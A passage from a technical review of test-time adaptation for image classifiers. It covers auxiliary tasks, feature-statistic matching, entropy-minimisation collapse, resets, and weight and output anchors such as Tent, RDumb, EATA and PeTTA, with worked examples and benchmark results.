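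Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the researchers also checked the condition by experiment. They measured the inner product and the improvement in error on 75 test sets, one for each corruption at each severity. The correlation between the two was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version. These results strongly support the explanation, but a deployed system cannot check whether its next update meets the condition, because computing ∇l_m requires the true label.

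Sun and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on video frames. Accuracy on ships rose from 66.7% to 77.8%, but on aeroplanes test-time training added nothing to the 70.2% from joint training. The aeroplane failure is easy to understand from the images. Most had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation without the network having to recognise the object. Without the margins, even a person often cannot tell whether a plane in an empty sky has been turned.

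The condition also covers only the main head. A probe with weights p outputs p·z, and the update changes this output by η (y_s − w·z) ‖x‖² (p·w). In the successful update above, the output of a probe that reads the second feature goes from 0.60 to 0.71. If 0.60 was correct, the update has improved the classifier but made the probe less accurate. Each component that reads the features needs its own gradient condition, and joint training prepares the auxiliary task only for the main head.

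One response is to choose an auxiliary task closer to the main one. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation in Multi-Center Cohorts* (Lu and Nemati, 2025) does this for intensive-care records from hospitals that differ in their patients, clinical practices and record systems. Its auxiliary tasks are to reconstruct the records and fill in hidden entries, and the method preferentially hides the entries that matter most to the ventilation prediction. The paper reports competitive classification performance across hospitals. Clinicians who read the model's internal features would need a separate test of those features.

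### Storing the mean and covariance

Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *TTT++*, showed that test-time training can make predictions worse under severe shifts. Their method uses a contrastive auxiliary task and adds a record of the source features. Before deployment, engineers run the source data through the encoder and store the mean μ_s and covariance C_s of the features. During deployment, the system penalises differences from these values. In its basic form the loss is

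L = L_contrastive + λ₁ ‖μ_t − μ_s‖² + λ₂ ‖C_t − C_s‖²

where μ_t and C_t come from the deployment stream and the last term sums the squared differences between matrix entries. The system needs no source pictures in use.

Small batches give poor estimates of a covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries when there are 2,048 features. A batch of 256 pictures can vary in at most 255 independent directions, so the estimated variance in all the others is zero, whatever the encoder does. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the statistics from a queue of recent data that is larger than the current batch. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) compared queues of 4,096 pictures with single batches of 256 or 128 and found that a queue can substantially improve methods that estimate the deployment distribution. However, a longer queue uses more memory and is slower to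 reflect changes in the data. Just after a car enters a tunnel, for example, the queue would still contain mostly pictures of the open road.

In a later comparison in *CTA* (2025), a frozen ResNet-50 correctly classified 26.9% of images with Gaussian noise, and TTT++ 75.9%. On impulse noise, they scored 15.2% and 70.5%. The paper's own method, CTA, also adapts with a contrastive loss, but it aligns a self-supervised encoder with the classifier before deployment and then keeps the classifier frozen. It reached 83.1% on Gaussian noise and 71.3% on impulse noise. Its Gaussian result varied by ±0.08 points, compared with ±5.05 for TTT++. Moment matching can therefore accompany a large recovery in accuracy, but these results don't separate its effect from that of the contrastive task, and they measure only the model's output.

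Matching the source mean also assumes that the stream has the same mix of classes as the source data. In the four-point example, where the head classifies by the sign of the first feature, suppose the stream contains only the two positive inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their mean is (1, 0) and the stored mean is (0, 0), so the loss penalises the encoder even though the head classifies both inputs correctly. On a motorway without pedestrians, the penalty would push the features of some vehicles towards the pedestrian side.

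### What the stored values detect

With all four inputs in the stream, the stored mean is (0, 0) and the stored covariance is the identity matrix. The table gives the squared distance from the stored values after each change to the features. The last two columns give this distance for the average feature vector of each class, averaged over the two classes. The source values for these class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first of the two columns uses the classes assigned by the frozen head, and the second uses the true classes.

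| Change to the features | Mean | Covariance | Class means from pseudo-labels | Class means from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | One class is empty | 1 |
| Add (3, 0) to every point | 9 | 0 | One class is empty | 9 |
| Swap the two features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Flip the sign of the first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Exchange the vectors of two inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Comparison with the stored mean reveals the shift, which VICReg's loss permits, and comparison with the stored covariance reveals the collapse. Neither reveals the swap, the flip or the exchange, because each of these leaves the batch with the same four points.

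The example is unusually symmetrical. Features in a real network have different means and standard deviations, so swapping them changes these statistics unless the swap also rescales them. If the first feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the second has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the change z′ = (2z₂, z₁/2) exchanges the information in the two features and preserves each feature's mean and standard deviation. If an update swapped the features without rescaling them, the matching loss could push the network towards this rescaling instead of undoing the swap.

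More generally, for any invertible covariance C and any orthogonal matrix Q, the features

z′ = μ + C^{1/2} Q C^{−1/2} (z − μ)

have the same mean and covariance as z. A linear map of 2,048 features has about 4.2 million free entries. Matching the covariance fixes roughly half of them and leaves the rest free, as rotations. Matching more of the distribution, such as its skewness, would exclude some of these rotations when the source features are lopsided. It would still not detect the exchange of two inputs, which leaves the entire distribution unchanged.

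Class means expose all five changes when computed with true labels, because they then link positions in feature space to the inputs' actual classes. But a deployed system has only pseudo-labels, which change with the features. After the flip, the inputs whose first feature was 1 have −1. The frozen head now assigns them to the negative class, where their mean is (−1, 0), the same as the stored mean. The inputs have swapped places, but their pseudo-labels have swapped too, so the class means don't reveal the flip.

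Choosing a different statistic cannot fix this. The frozen head computes each pseudo-label from the feature vector, so every statistic computed from features and pseudo-labels depends only on the distribution of the features. An update that leaves this distribution unchanged also leaves all such statistics unchanged. Detecting a swap or a flip requires a reference that the update cannot change along with the features, such as the true label of a stored picture or the feature vector that the original encoder gave it.

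### Correcting the features without updating the encoder

A system that never changes the encoder avoids self-inflicted swaps altogether. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps a running mean μ̃ of the deployment features and subtracts it from each feature z, so the head receives z − μ̃. It takes no gradient step, and it stores no source mean because it assumes that mean is zero.

Murphy and colleagues justify this assumption with neural collapse, a regular arrangement that features approach late in supervised training. The features of each class gather around one point. These points are equally spaced, and each lines up with the head's weights for its class. (This is separate from the collapse that adaptation can cause.) When the classes are balanced, the arrangement centres on the origin.

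They tested the idea by encoding the same ImageNet pictures with and without heavy Gaussian noise. The average cosine similarity between the two feature vectors was −0.44, so on average the noisy vector pointed away from the clean one. Subtracting the true difference between the clean and noisy means raised the similarity to 0.51, and subtracting only the deployment mean raised it to 0.49. Because each comparison uses the same picture in both conditions, this is direct evidence that the features moved back towards their old positions. Much of the change remained, since one shared vector cannot undo effects that differ between classes and pictures.

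NEO modestly improved a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 55.6% to 59.2%, after a single batch of 64 images. Like other mean-matching methods, it is weak when the stream contains few classes. In the four-point example with only positive inputs, it would subtract (1, 0) and leave the head with a first feature of zero. However, Murphy and colleagues found that adapting to one ImageNet class improved accuracy on the other 999, so the shift common to all classes was apparently larger than that class's own offset.

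NEO has an advantage for people who monitor the model because they can reverse it exactly. It leaves the encoder unchanged, and adding μ̃ back recovers the original features. Engineers can run a probe on either version of the features, but they would have to test which works better in fog.

*Test-time Correlation Alignment* (2025) extends this approach from the mean to the correlations between features. It has no stored source covariance, so it substitutes the deployment examples about which the model is most certain and applies a linear transformation that aligns the other features with them. This avoids updating the encoder, but the reference now depends on the model's confidence, so if fog makes the model confidently misclassify lorries, the features of those lorries can become part of the reference.

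### The head's weights as reference points

The frozen head is a natural reference because every system has one and the update doesn't change it. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between each feature vector and each class's weight vector, after scaling both to length 1. On corrupted images that the model misclassified, the features were far from the weights of the true class and closer to those of the wrong class. The gap widened as the corruption became more severe.

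Their method, NCTTA, combines entropy minimisation with a loss that pulls each feature vector towards the weights of likely classes and away from those of the others. It chooses the likely classes using both the model's predicted probabilities and the feature vector's distances to the weights. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, accuracy was 38.9% with the model frozen, 51.9% with Tent and 66.5% with NCTTA. Using the true labels, Chen and colleagues also found that under Gaussian noise, features stayed closer to the correct class's weights with NCTTA than with Tent.

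Their results on Waterbirds suggest that average accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy on one group. This data set tests whether a classifier relies on misleading cues. Most of its waterbirds appear in front of water and most of its landbirds in front of land. The frozen model was right 92.1% of the time overall and 70.9% of the time on its worst group. Tent barely changed overall accuracy, at 91.7%, but lowered worst-group accuracy to 63.5%. We would expect this drop if the update had moved features from the bird towards the background, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm that it did. NCTTA raised overall accuracy to 93.1% and worst-group accuracy to 76.6%.

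Even so, NCTTA would not correct the flip in the four-point example. An input that belongs to the positive class now has the features (−1, 1). Its distance is 1.85 to the positive weights (1, 0) and 0.77 to the negative weights (−1, 0), so the method pulls it further towards the wrong class. The weights are fixed, but the method still uses the features to choose which weights apply to an input.

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, go some way towards fixing that choice. Their method, OriTTA, works on one picture at a time. Before deployment, it creates an artificial picture for each class by adjusting pixels until the original model assigns them to that class with high confidence. From these pictures and the head's weights it calculates a centre ω and one target point per class,

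μ_c = ω + s v_c

where v_c is the direction of the class's weights after subtracting the average over all classes, and s is the typical distance of the artificial pictures' features from ω. These targets never change. During deployment, the method adjusts only features that already lie near the target for their predicted class.

OriTTA also keeps one picture per class in memory. It starts with the artificial pictures and replaces them with real ones that the model classifies with enough confidence. At intervals it encodes each stored picture again and pulls its features towards the target for the label it had when it entered the memory. Hwang and colleagues considered and rejected relabelling the pictures with the current model, because this "would let a drifting model relabel its own bank". Keeping the old label avoids this problem, which pseudo-labelled class means also have. If the features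 of cats and dogs trade places, the stored cat is far from the cat target and the loss rises.

The protection lasts only until the old pictures are replaced. A model that already confuses cats and dogs can confidently store a new picture of a dog as its "cat", and the memory then supports the error. Swapping two classes would not trigger the method's emergency reset either, which restores the original weights when more than a quarter of the stored pictures receive the same prediction. After a swap, each stored picture still receives a different prediction.

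OriTTA's stability results are nevertheless strong. In 100 runs on ImageNet-C fog with a ResNet-50, three recent methods based on entropy minimisation fell below 5% accuracy in 66, 33 and 62 runs. OriTTA never did, and averaged 59.0%. When the model had to adapt to all 15 corruptions in sequence, OriTTA averaged 40.8%, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative. Hwang and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions, and they note that the method would not suit a head trained on very unequal class sizes.

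OriTTA's distance measure excludes the feature directions that the head doesn't use, which make up about half of the ResNet-50's features. Including them lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but probes may still rely on them. On CIFAR-10, the head uses only nine of 640 directions, so the class targets don't constrain the other 631.

### Comparing a picture with its own clean version

A reference for each individual picture covers more than a reference for each class. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, use one that spans many layers of the network. They define a picture's hidden trajectory as the sequence of average feature vectors (h_1, …, h_L) after each of the network's L blocks. Before deployment, their method, Drift-TTA, corrupts a clean picture and trains small added modules, called adapters, to bring the corrupted picture's trajectory back to the clean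 one:

Σ_l w_l ‖h_l(corrupted picture, with adapters) − h_l(clean picture, original network)‖²

Another term matches the final class scores, and a further term penalizes changes the adapters make to the trajectory of a clean picture. Swaps, flips and exchanges all increase this loss because the adapters can't alter the original network's response to each picture.

During deployment, the original network and the adapters stay frozen. The system adjusts only the strength of each adapter (36 numbers in total for the vision transformers) by entropy minimisation, and resets these strengths after every batch. The entropy loss does not use the clean trajectory, but it can only strengthen or weaken corrections that the adapters have already learned.

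Sabour and colleagues trained the adapters on 14 families of corruption and tested them on the one they had left out. On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 78.2%, and accuracy on fog rose from 57.1% to 75.2%. A second version needs no clean pictures because it learns to reverse extra corruption added to already corrupted ones. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, but on impulse noise it lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 45.3%. All of these figures come from a single run.

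The paper also shows that two summaries of the trajectories, based on the lengths of the steps between layers and the angles between successive vectors, return towards their clean values. Rotating the vectors of every layer together would change neither summary, so these plots are weaker evidence of stable features than the training loss. The paper adds that its theoretical bounds don't guarantee recovery of the clean trajectory.

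Engineers can supply such a specific reference by adding artificial fog to a clear photograph, which gives a perfectly matched pair, but a camera in real fog never records the clear version of the same moment. Drift-TTA therefore checks the features against individual pictures only before deployment. After deployment, a system could periodically encode a fixed set of stored clear pictures and compare the results with their original features. This would show whether the updates had changed the encoder's response to clear pictures, but not whether its features still represent the right things in fog.

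## Tent on long streams: collapse, resets and weight anchors

TTT++, OriTTA and Drift-TTA all require preparation before deployment, such as training on a second task, storing pictures or using artificial corruptions. Tent needs only the trained model and the stream, so engineers can apply it to many existing classifiers. Many later methods build on its loss. But that loss doesn't compare the features with any from before deployment, and on long streams Tent's accuracy can fall far below the frozen model's. Later methods try to prevent this by resetting the weights or keeping them near a reference.

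Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed minimising the entropy of the model's predictions,

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. For two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693. Wang and colleagues chose this loss because confident predictions are more often right. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption raised the entropy.

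Tent changes only the normalisation layers. For each channel of features, such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β:

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

Tent recomputes μ and σ from each batch and adjusts the scales γ and shifts β by gradient descent on the batch's average prediction entropy. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. All other parameters, including those in the head, stay fixed.

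On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing μ and σ alone. In the same paper, it failed on one of the harder shifts, raising the error of a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on photographs of house numbers.

### A confident step in the wrong direction

A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier gives each picture a score a, and the probability of "vehicle" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), so a positive score means "vehicle" and a negative one "pedestrian". Tent can adjust only a shift β, which starts at 0 and adds the same amount to every score. The derivative of the entropy with respect to a score is −a p(1 − p), so one step of gradient descent changes the shift by

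Δβ = η × average of a_i p_i (1 − p_i)

Positive scores push β up and negative scores push it down. Suppose fog has raised all the scores, so that one of two pedestrians already has a score on the wrong side of zero. With a learning rate of η = 2, β moves by 0.24.

| Picture | Score before | Probability of "vehicle" before | Probability of "vehicle" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vehicle | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
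| Second vehicle | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| First pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Second pedestrian | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The average probability of the chosen class rises from 0.70 to 0.72 and the average entropy falls from 0.575 to 0.543, so the step succeeds by Tent's measure. But accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, because the model now classifies the second pedestrian as a vehicle. With a shift of −0.75, the model would have classified all four pictures correctly, but the average entropy would have risen to 0.623.

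After this step all four scores are positive, so every further step raises β. At β = 10 the model assigns each picture a probability above 99.99% of being a vehicle, and the average entropy is 0.0003. A perfect and fully confident classifier would also have an entropy near zero, so we cannot use the loss to distinguish it from this model.

Wang and colleagues noted that optimising a single prediction has this trivial solution. They expected shared parameters to prevent it, because each update applies to the whole batch. Sharing helps when the pictures' gradients have opposite signs and similar sizes. In the example, three pictures push β up, and the one that pushes it down has the smallest gradient because its score is closest to zero.

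The first steps cause a displacement in the sense used earlier. The scores keep their order, so a refitted threshold would still separate vehicles from pedestrians. In a deep network, the shifts also affect earlier layers. They can push features there into a range where the next layer no longer responds to them, and refitting the head then does not help.

### How corruption starts the lean

In the example, fog had already tilted the scores towards "vehicle" before Tent made its first update. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, argue that real collapses start the same way. When conditions change, the feature clusters of different classes drift and partly merge, while the head's decision boundary stays where it was. The model then assigns some images to neighbouring classes. Entropy minimisation pulls a merged cluster together as one group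 on one side of the boundary, which makes the next update more lopsided.

Entropy minimisation reduced a classifier's bias towards calling tissue slides normal at one hospital and increased it at another. The classifier had learned to separate tumour from normal tissue at a different hospital. At the second hospital, 49.8% of the slides were normal, and the model called 62.8% normal before entropy minimisation and 52.4% after. At the third, 49.6% were normal, and the model called 85.0% normal before entropy minimisation. Afterwards it called every slide normal and missed every tumour.

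Fog had a similar effect on ImageNet pictures. Only 0.2% of the pictures showed geysers, but at the highest fog severity the frozen model classified 25.5% of all the pictures as geysers, and the adapted model 99.3%. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog looks like a geyser's steam.

These cases fit the explanation and add that a mild lean can correct itself while a severe one grows. The two new hospitals may differ in other ways, so the comparison alone does not prove that the lean decides the outcome. The remedy, DSBR, is a better test because it acts on the lean directly. It divides each picture's entropy by K P_k, where K is the number of classes and P_k is the recent share of predictions for the class the model chose. At the third hospital, a slide the model calls normal would get a weight of 0.59 and one it calls a tumour a weight of 3.33, so each answer contributes half of the loss.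 Nielen and colleagues report that DSBR prevented collapse on four medical data sets and ImageNet-C, and matched or outperformed leading methods.

DSBR still relies on the model's own predictions. If the model classifies a tumour as normal, the update still increases confidence in that prediction, but less strongly.

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, trace the same process in vision-language models such as CLIP. These models classify a picture by comparing its features with the features of a short text for each class. They divide the cosine similarities by a small constant, the temperature τ, then convert the results into probabilities. Under Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the features of different CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 0.79 to 0.92. Kang and Guo call this feature compression. Across 15 corruptions, accuracy fell more when compression was stronger (correlation 0.91).

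Two propositions connect compression to collapse. Suppose all the picture features, scaled to length 1, lie within a distance ε of one direction, and that along this direction the best-matching class k* leads every other class by at least ρ in cosine similarity. If ρ is greater than 2ε, the average probability of k* over the batch is at least

1 − (K − 1) exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

No picture is then far enough from the shared direction for the model to predict another class. With ten classes, τ = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 97.8%. The second proposition concerns batches in which k* is the most probable class for every picture. If the average entropy is L, the average probability of k* is at least e^(−L). When the loss falls to 0.1, that average probability must therefore exceed 90%.

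These propositions describe the end of the process better than its beginning. If CLIP ranked the same class first for every noisy picture, its accuracy on ten equally common classes would be 10%, but without adaptation it classifies 44.7% of the noisy pictures correctly. The evidence that a partial bias toward one class grows into a complete one is experimental. On the CIFAR-10-C corruptions where Tent collapsed with CLIP, the most commonly predicted class made up 80.1% of predictions on average, and accuracy fell from 43.7% to 23.1%.

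### CAMA's guarantee

CAMA adds a term to the entropy loss that acts on the batch's average prediction p̄:

L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) + λ KL(p̄ ‖ π)

B is the batch size, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p̄ equals the reference π and grows as they differ more. The reference is an estimate of how common each class is in the stream. CAMA computes it from the first few batches, before any update, using only the order in which the model ranks the classes for each picture, because the probabilities exaggerate the lean towards some classes.

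The theorem assumes the worst case, in which compression has made all the predictions in a batch identical. The loss then depends on a single distribution p, and for λ > 1 it has exactly one minimum,

p_k ∝ π_k^(λ/(λ−1))

This minimum gives every class some probability because π does. For λ below 1, including plain entropy minimisation (λ = 0), every minimum gives all the probability to one class.

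The theorem rules out complete certainty in one class, but it does not show that different pictures will receive different answers again. For two classes with π = (0.6, 0.4) and λ = 2, the minimum is at p = (0.69, 0.31). Because the theorem assumes identical predictions for all pictures, the classifier still assigns every picture to the first class. The guarantee also does not hold at λ = 1, the lowest value that CAMA allows. CAMA brings λ closer to 1 when batches are small. With 1,000 classes and 64 pictures per batch, it reduces λ − 1 to 6% of its unadjusted value.

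The experiments support CAMA more strongly than the theorem does. On CIFAR-10-C, CLIP scored 61.2% without adaptation, 62.0% with Tent and 79.5% with CAMA. On ImageNet-C, it scored 24.5%, 25.2% and 34.9%. Kang and Guo tested seven vision-language models on three benchmarks, and CAMA had the highest accuracy in 20 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations. In most of these tests, they reset the model whenever the corruption changed. When they ran CAMA through all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions without resets, its accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the result with resets.

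CAMA separates the features again but does not return them to their original positions. On the corruptions where Tent collapsed, it lowered the average cosine similarity between CLIP's image features from 0.91 to 0.68, well below the 0.79 for clean images. It also adapts the normalisation layers of the text encoder, so the embeddings of the class descriptions move too. The reference identifies classes only by how common they are, so if cats and dogs are equally frequent, swapping all their predictions leaves the loss unchanged.

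### Streams of millions of pictures

Most of the results so far come from streams of at most a few hundred thousand pictures. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million pictures in each run. Every picture has two corruptions, and as one fades the other grows. Press and colleagues first measured the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50 on more than 463 million corrupted pictures. They then chose sequences on which its accuracy stays close to 34%, 17% or 2%, so that a fall in an adapting model's accuracy can't come from harder pictures.

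Press and colleagues count a model as collapsed once it is less accurate than the frozen model, a broader definition than the one used here. By that standard, seven published methods collapsed. At medium difficulty, the frozen model's accuracy was 17.3% and Tent's was 1.4%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics for each batch, without any gradient step, gave 27.9%.

Some of these failures did not appear in shorter tests. ETA, a version of entropy minimisation that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions, seemed stable on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, where it reached 43.8% accuracy, but it fell to 1.1% on medium CCC.

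RDumb uses ETA's loss and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. The resets raised accuracy on medium CCC from 1.1% to 38.9%. The next-best method that Press and colleagues tested, EATA, scored 35.4%. Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, and RDumb processes 64,000 between resets. If a car's camera supplied ten images a second, the model would reset every 107 minutes and then take about 21 minutes to reach its best accuracy again.

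RDumb doesn't outperform the frozen model with every network. With a vision transformer on medium CCC, it scored 50.2% against the frozen model's 42.0%, but with a Swin transformer on the hardest version of CCC, it scored 8.0% against 9.3%.

Resetting on a fixed schedule can discard a good adaptation or let a bad one continue. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model only when its predictions change abruptly. It tracks the running average and spread of the prediction entropy, and resets when the current entropy differs from the average by more than k times the spread. Of the values tested for k, 2.5 worked best. A second version applies the same rule to the divergence between current and past predictions.

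On medium CCC streams of one million images, full resets triggered by entropy averaged 44.2% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. The gain was 5.7 points when the corruption changed fastest and 0.5 when it changed slowest. Soft resets, which move the weights only part of the way back, averaged 41.7%, almost the same as RDumb. The paper's abstract and conclusion give different figures for the overall gain, and its table supports a gain of about two to three points.

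The trigger responds to abrupt change, so a switch from fog to snow can set it off even while the adaptation is still useful. It can miss a slow collapse, because the running average can fall along with the entropy and the current value then never looks unusual. Malicious inputs can also degrade an adapting model, and Mishra lists adversarial perturbations among the conditions in which these signals may be unreliable.

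*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests the timing and extent of resets on streams at three levels of difficulty. With the paper's own update method, resetting at a fixed interval of 1,000 averaged 7.7%, an interval of 20,000 averaged 35.9%, and resets triggered by signs of collapse averaged 38.3%. Restoring half of the layers worked better than restoring a fifth (37.9% against 35.4%), and the later half was the best choice. A partial reset has a drawback for anyone reading internal features, because the restored layers were trained on the output of the original early layers and now receive the output of adapted ones.

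### Penalising distance from the original weights

A penalty can slow the drift without interrupting adaptation. EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), adds one to ETA's loss:

L = L_ETA + λ Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i⁰ is the original value of weight i, and ω_i measures how much that weight matters on ordinary data. Before adaptation, engineers run Q unlabelled pictures from the original conditions through the model to get pseudo-labels ŷ_q, and compute

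ω_i = (1/Q) Σ_q (∂ℓ(x_q, ŷ_q)/∂θ_i)²

where ℓ is the classification loss. This average squared gradient is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. If a small change in a weight would alter the loss sharply, the penalty holds that weight tightly. Other weights can move further.

*SPARNet* (2025) uses a penalty of the same form but measures each weight's importance by how sensitive the model's outputs are to it. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Super-Resolution with Second-Order Degradation and Reconstruction* (2023), which sharpens low-resolution pictures, freezes the most important weights instead of penalising changes to them.

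ETA is EATA without the penalty, so comparing the two in the results from Press and colleagues shows the penalty's effect. The penalty lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8% on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, but raised it from 1.1% to 35.4% on medium CCC. The protection also depends on the network. With a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on medium CCC, below the frozen model's 42.0%, and a stronger penalty did not help.

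The penalty resists good and bad changes alike. In the two-class example, it pulls β towards 0 from both sides, so it would limit the harmful rise but also resist the shift of −0.75 that classifies all four pictures correctly.

*Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) introduced ROID, which mixes a little of the original weights back in after every step:

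θ_{t+1} = c θ_t + (1 − c) θ_0

With c = 0.99, a constant push of size g can move a weight at most 99g from its original value, however long the stream runs. Movement within that bound may still be harmful. In later tests on streams that present similar classes together, ROID's error on CIFAR-10-C stayed near 72.7% over 20 passes, compared with 43.5% for the frozen model.

### Slow-moving and frozen teachers

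CoTTA, from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), trains a student model on pseudo-labels from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's, as in MoCo v3. When the model seems unsure, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered versions of the image. CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at each step.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, question whether such a teacher is an anchor at all. The survey by Maharana and colleagues suggests that this arrangement prevents collapse. But if the teacher keeps a fraction m of its old weights at each step, its weights after n steps are

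m^n θ_0 + (1 − m) Σ_i m^(n−i) θ_i^student

With the usual m = 0.999, the original weights directly contribute about 0.005% of the teacher's weights after 10,000 steps. The rest comes from past students, including their errors.

CoTTA's random restoration only partly limits drift. It returns each weight to its original value about once every 1,000 steps, the same interval at which RDumb resets the whole model. But CoTTA restores the weights at different times, so the full model never returns to its original state, and restored weights are used alongside weights that have changed. CoTTA scored 7.7% on medium CCC. The two methods also use different losses, so the timing of restoration explains at most part of the gap between their scores.

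Sójka and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, setting m to 1 so that the teacher's weights never change. They first used CoTTA's consistency loss without restoration. On one pass through ImageNet-C, the student scored 27.3% with a moving teacher and 28.8% with a frozen one. Over 20 passes, it averaged 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one. On CCC, the averages were 1.6% and 27.2%, respectively.

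A frozen teacher can still help because the student learns to give the same answer for altered views of a picture. In most of the experiments, the student became more accurate than the teacher. However, a frozen teacher can restrict the student too much. With the full CoTTA method and batches of 64, freezing the teacher lowered average accuracy over 20 passes through ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%.

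That advantage of the moving teacher may be temporary. Sójka and colleagues counted the images that the original model classifies correctly but the adapted model gets wrong. The count rose with every pass for CoTTA but stayed level with a frozen teacher. In a related test, a very slow-moving teacher (m = 0.9999) beat the frozen one over 20 passes but did much worse over 100.

### A penalty that grows with divergence

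Deployed models often face recurring conditions, such as the daily changes of light seen by a surveillance camera. Hoang, Vo and Do therefore ran models through the same corruptions 20 times (*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, 2023). The error of RoTTA, an earlier method with a slowly updated teacher model, rose from 24.6% on the first pass through CIFAR-10-C to 70.3% on the twentieth.

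By then RoTTA classified almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as aeroplanes. Classes with similar features in the original model were the most likely to merge, which is consistent with Nielen and colleagues' account of merging clusters.

Hoang and colleagues' method, PeTTA, measures how far the features have moved and adjusts the anchor accordingly. For each class y, it compares a running mean of the features, μ_t, with the stored mean μ_0 from before deployment:

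γ = 1 − exp(−(μ_t − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (μ_t − μ_0))

Σ_0 holds the original variances. γ is 0.22 if one feature's mean moves by half a standard deviation and 0.63 if it moves by a whole one. PeTTA averages γ over the predicted classes, then multiplies the weight penalty by this average and the teacher's rate of change by one minus the average, so the model can adapt freely near its starting point and slows down as it moves away.

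PeTTA also has an anchor loss that penalises differences between the current model's class probabilities and the original model's for the same picture. PeTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C was 24.3% on the first pass and 23.0% on the twentieth. On ImageNet-C it fell from 65.3% to 60.2%.

In these tests, keeping the model's answers close to the original ones prevented far more damage than keeping its weights close. Without either anchor, the average error over 20 passes through ImageNet-C was 93.4%. A fixed weight penalty lowered this only to 92.9%. The output anchor alone lowered it to 68.1%, and the complete method to 60.5%.

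Sójka and colleagues compared several of these methods under common conditions. The table gives their accuracy for a ResNet-50 with batches of 64.

| Method | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Tent | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| EATA | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| CoTTA | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| CoTTA with a frozen teacher | 35.4% | 26.3% |
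| PeTTA | 36.9% | 13.4% |
| RDumb | 41.7% | 37.0% |

RDumb, published three years earlier, had the highest average across the study's five long streams at this batch size. On CCC, only RDumb and EATA clearly beat simply recomputing normalisation statistics, which carries no learned change from one batch to the next and so cannot accumulate errors.

PeTTA's result on CCC in the later study contradicts its own paper, which reported an accuracy of 36% (64% error) against 25% for RDumb. The comparison in that paper may have disadvantaged RDumb. Hoang and colleagues describe it as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset it after 1,000 steps of 64 images and found that shorter intervals lowered accuracy. That would not explain why PeTTA did so much worse in the later study. Both the PeTTA paper and the later study support its stability over repeated corruptions, but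 its stability on CCC remains in dispute.

### What the anchors hold fixed in the features

One advantage of a weight anchor over stored averages and covariances is that it refers to the original encoder, which assigns a specific feature vector to each picture. If the weights return exactly to their starting values, every swap or flip in the features is undone, including those that leave the overall feature distribution unchanged.

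The guarantee is much weaker when the weights are merely close. For a small update, the change in a picture's features is approximately

f(x; θ) − f(x; θ_0) ≈ J(x)(θ − θ_0)

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the weights. A plain penalty limits the second factor but ignores the first, so a small step in a sensitive direction can change the features more than a large step elsewhere. EATA allows for sensitivity, but only that of the classification loss. Suppose a weight has a slight effect on the class scores and a strong effect on a feature that a probe uses to judge visibility. EATA gives it a small ω, so over a long stream the weight can move far enough to make the probe wrong while the classifier stays accurate.

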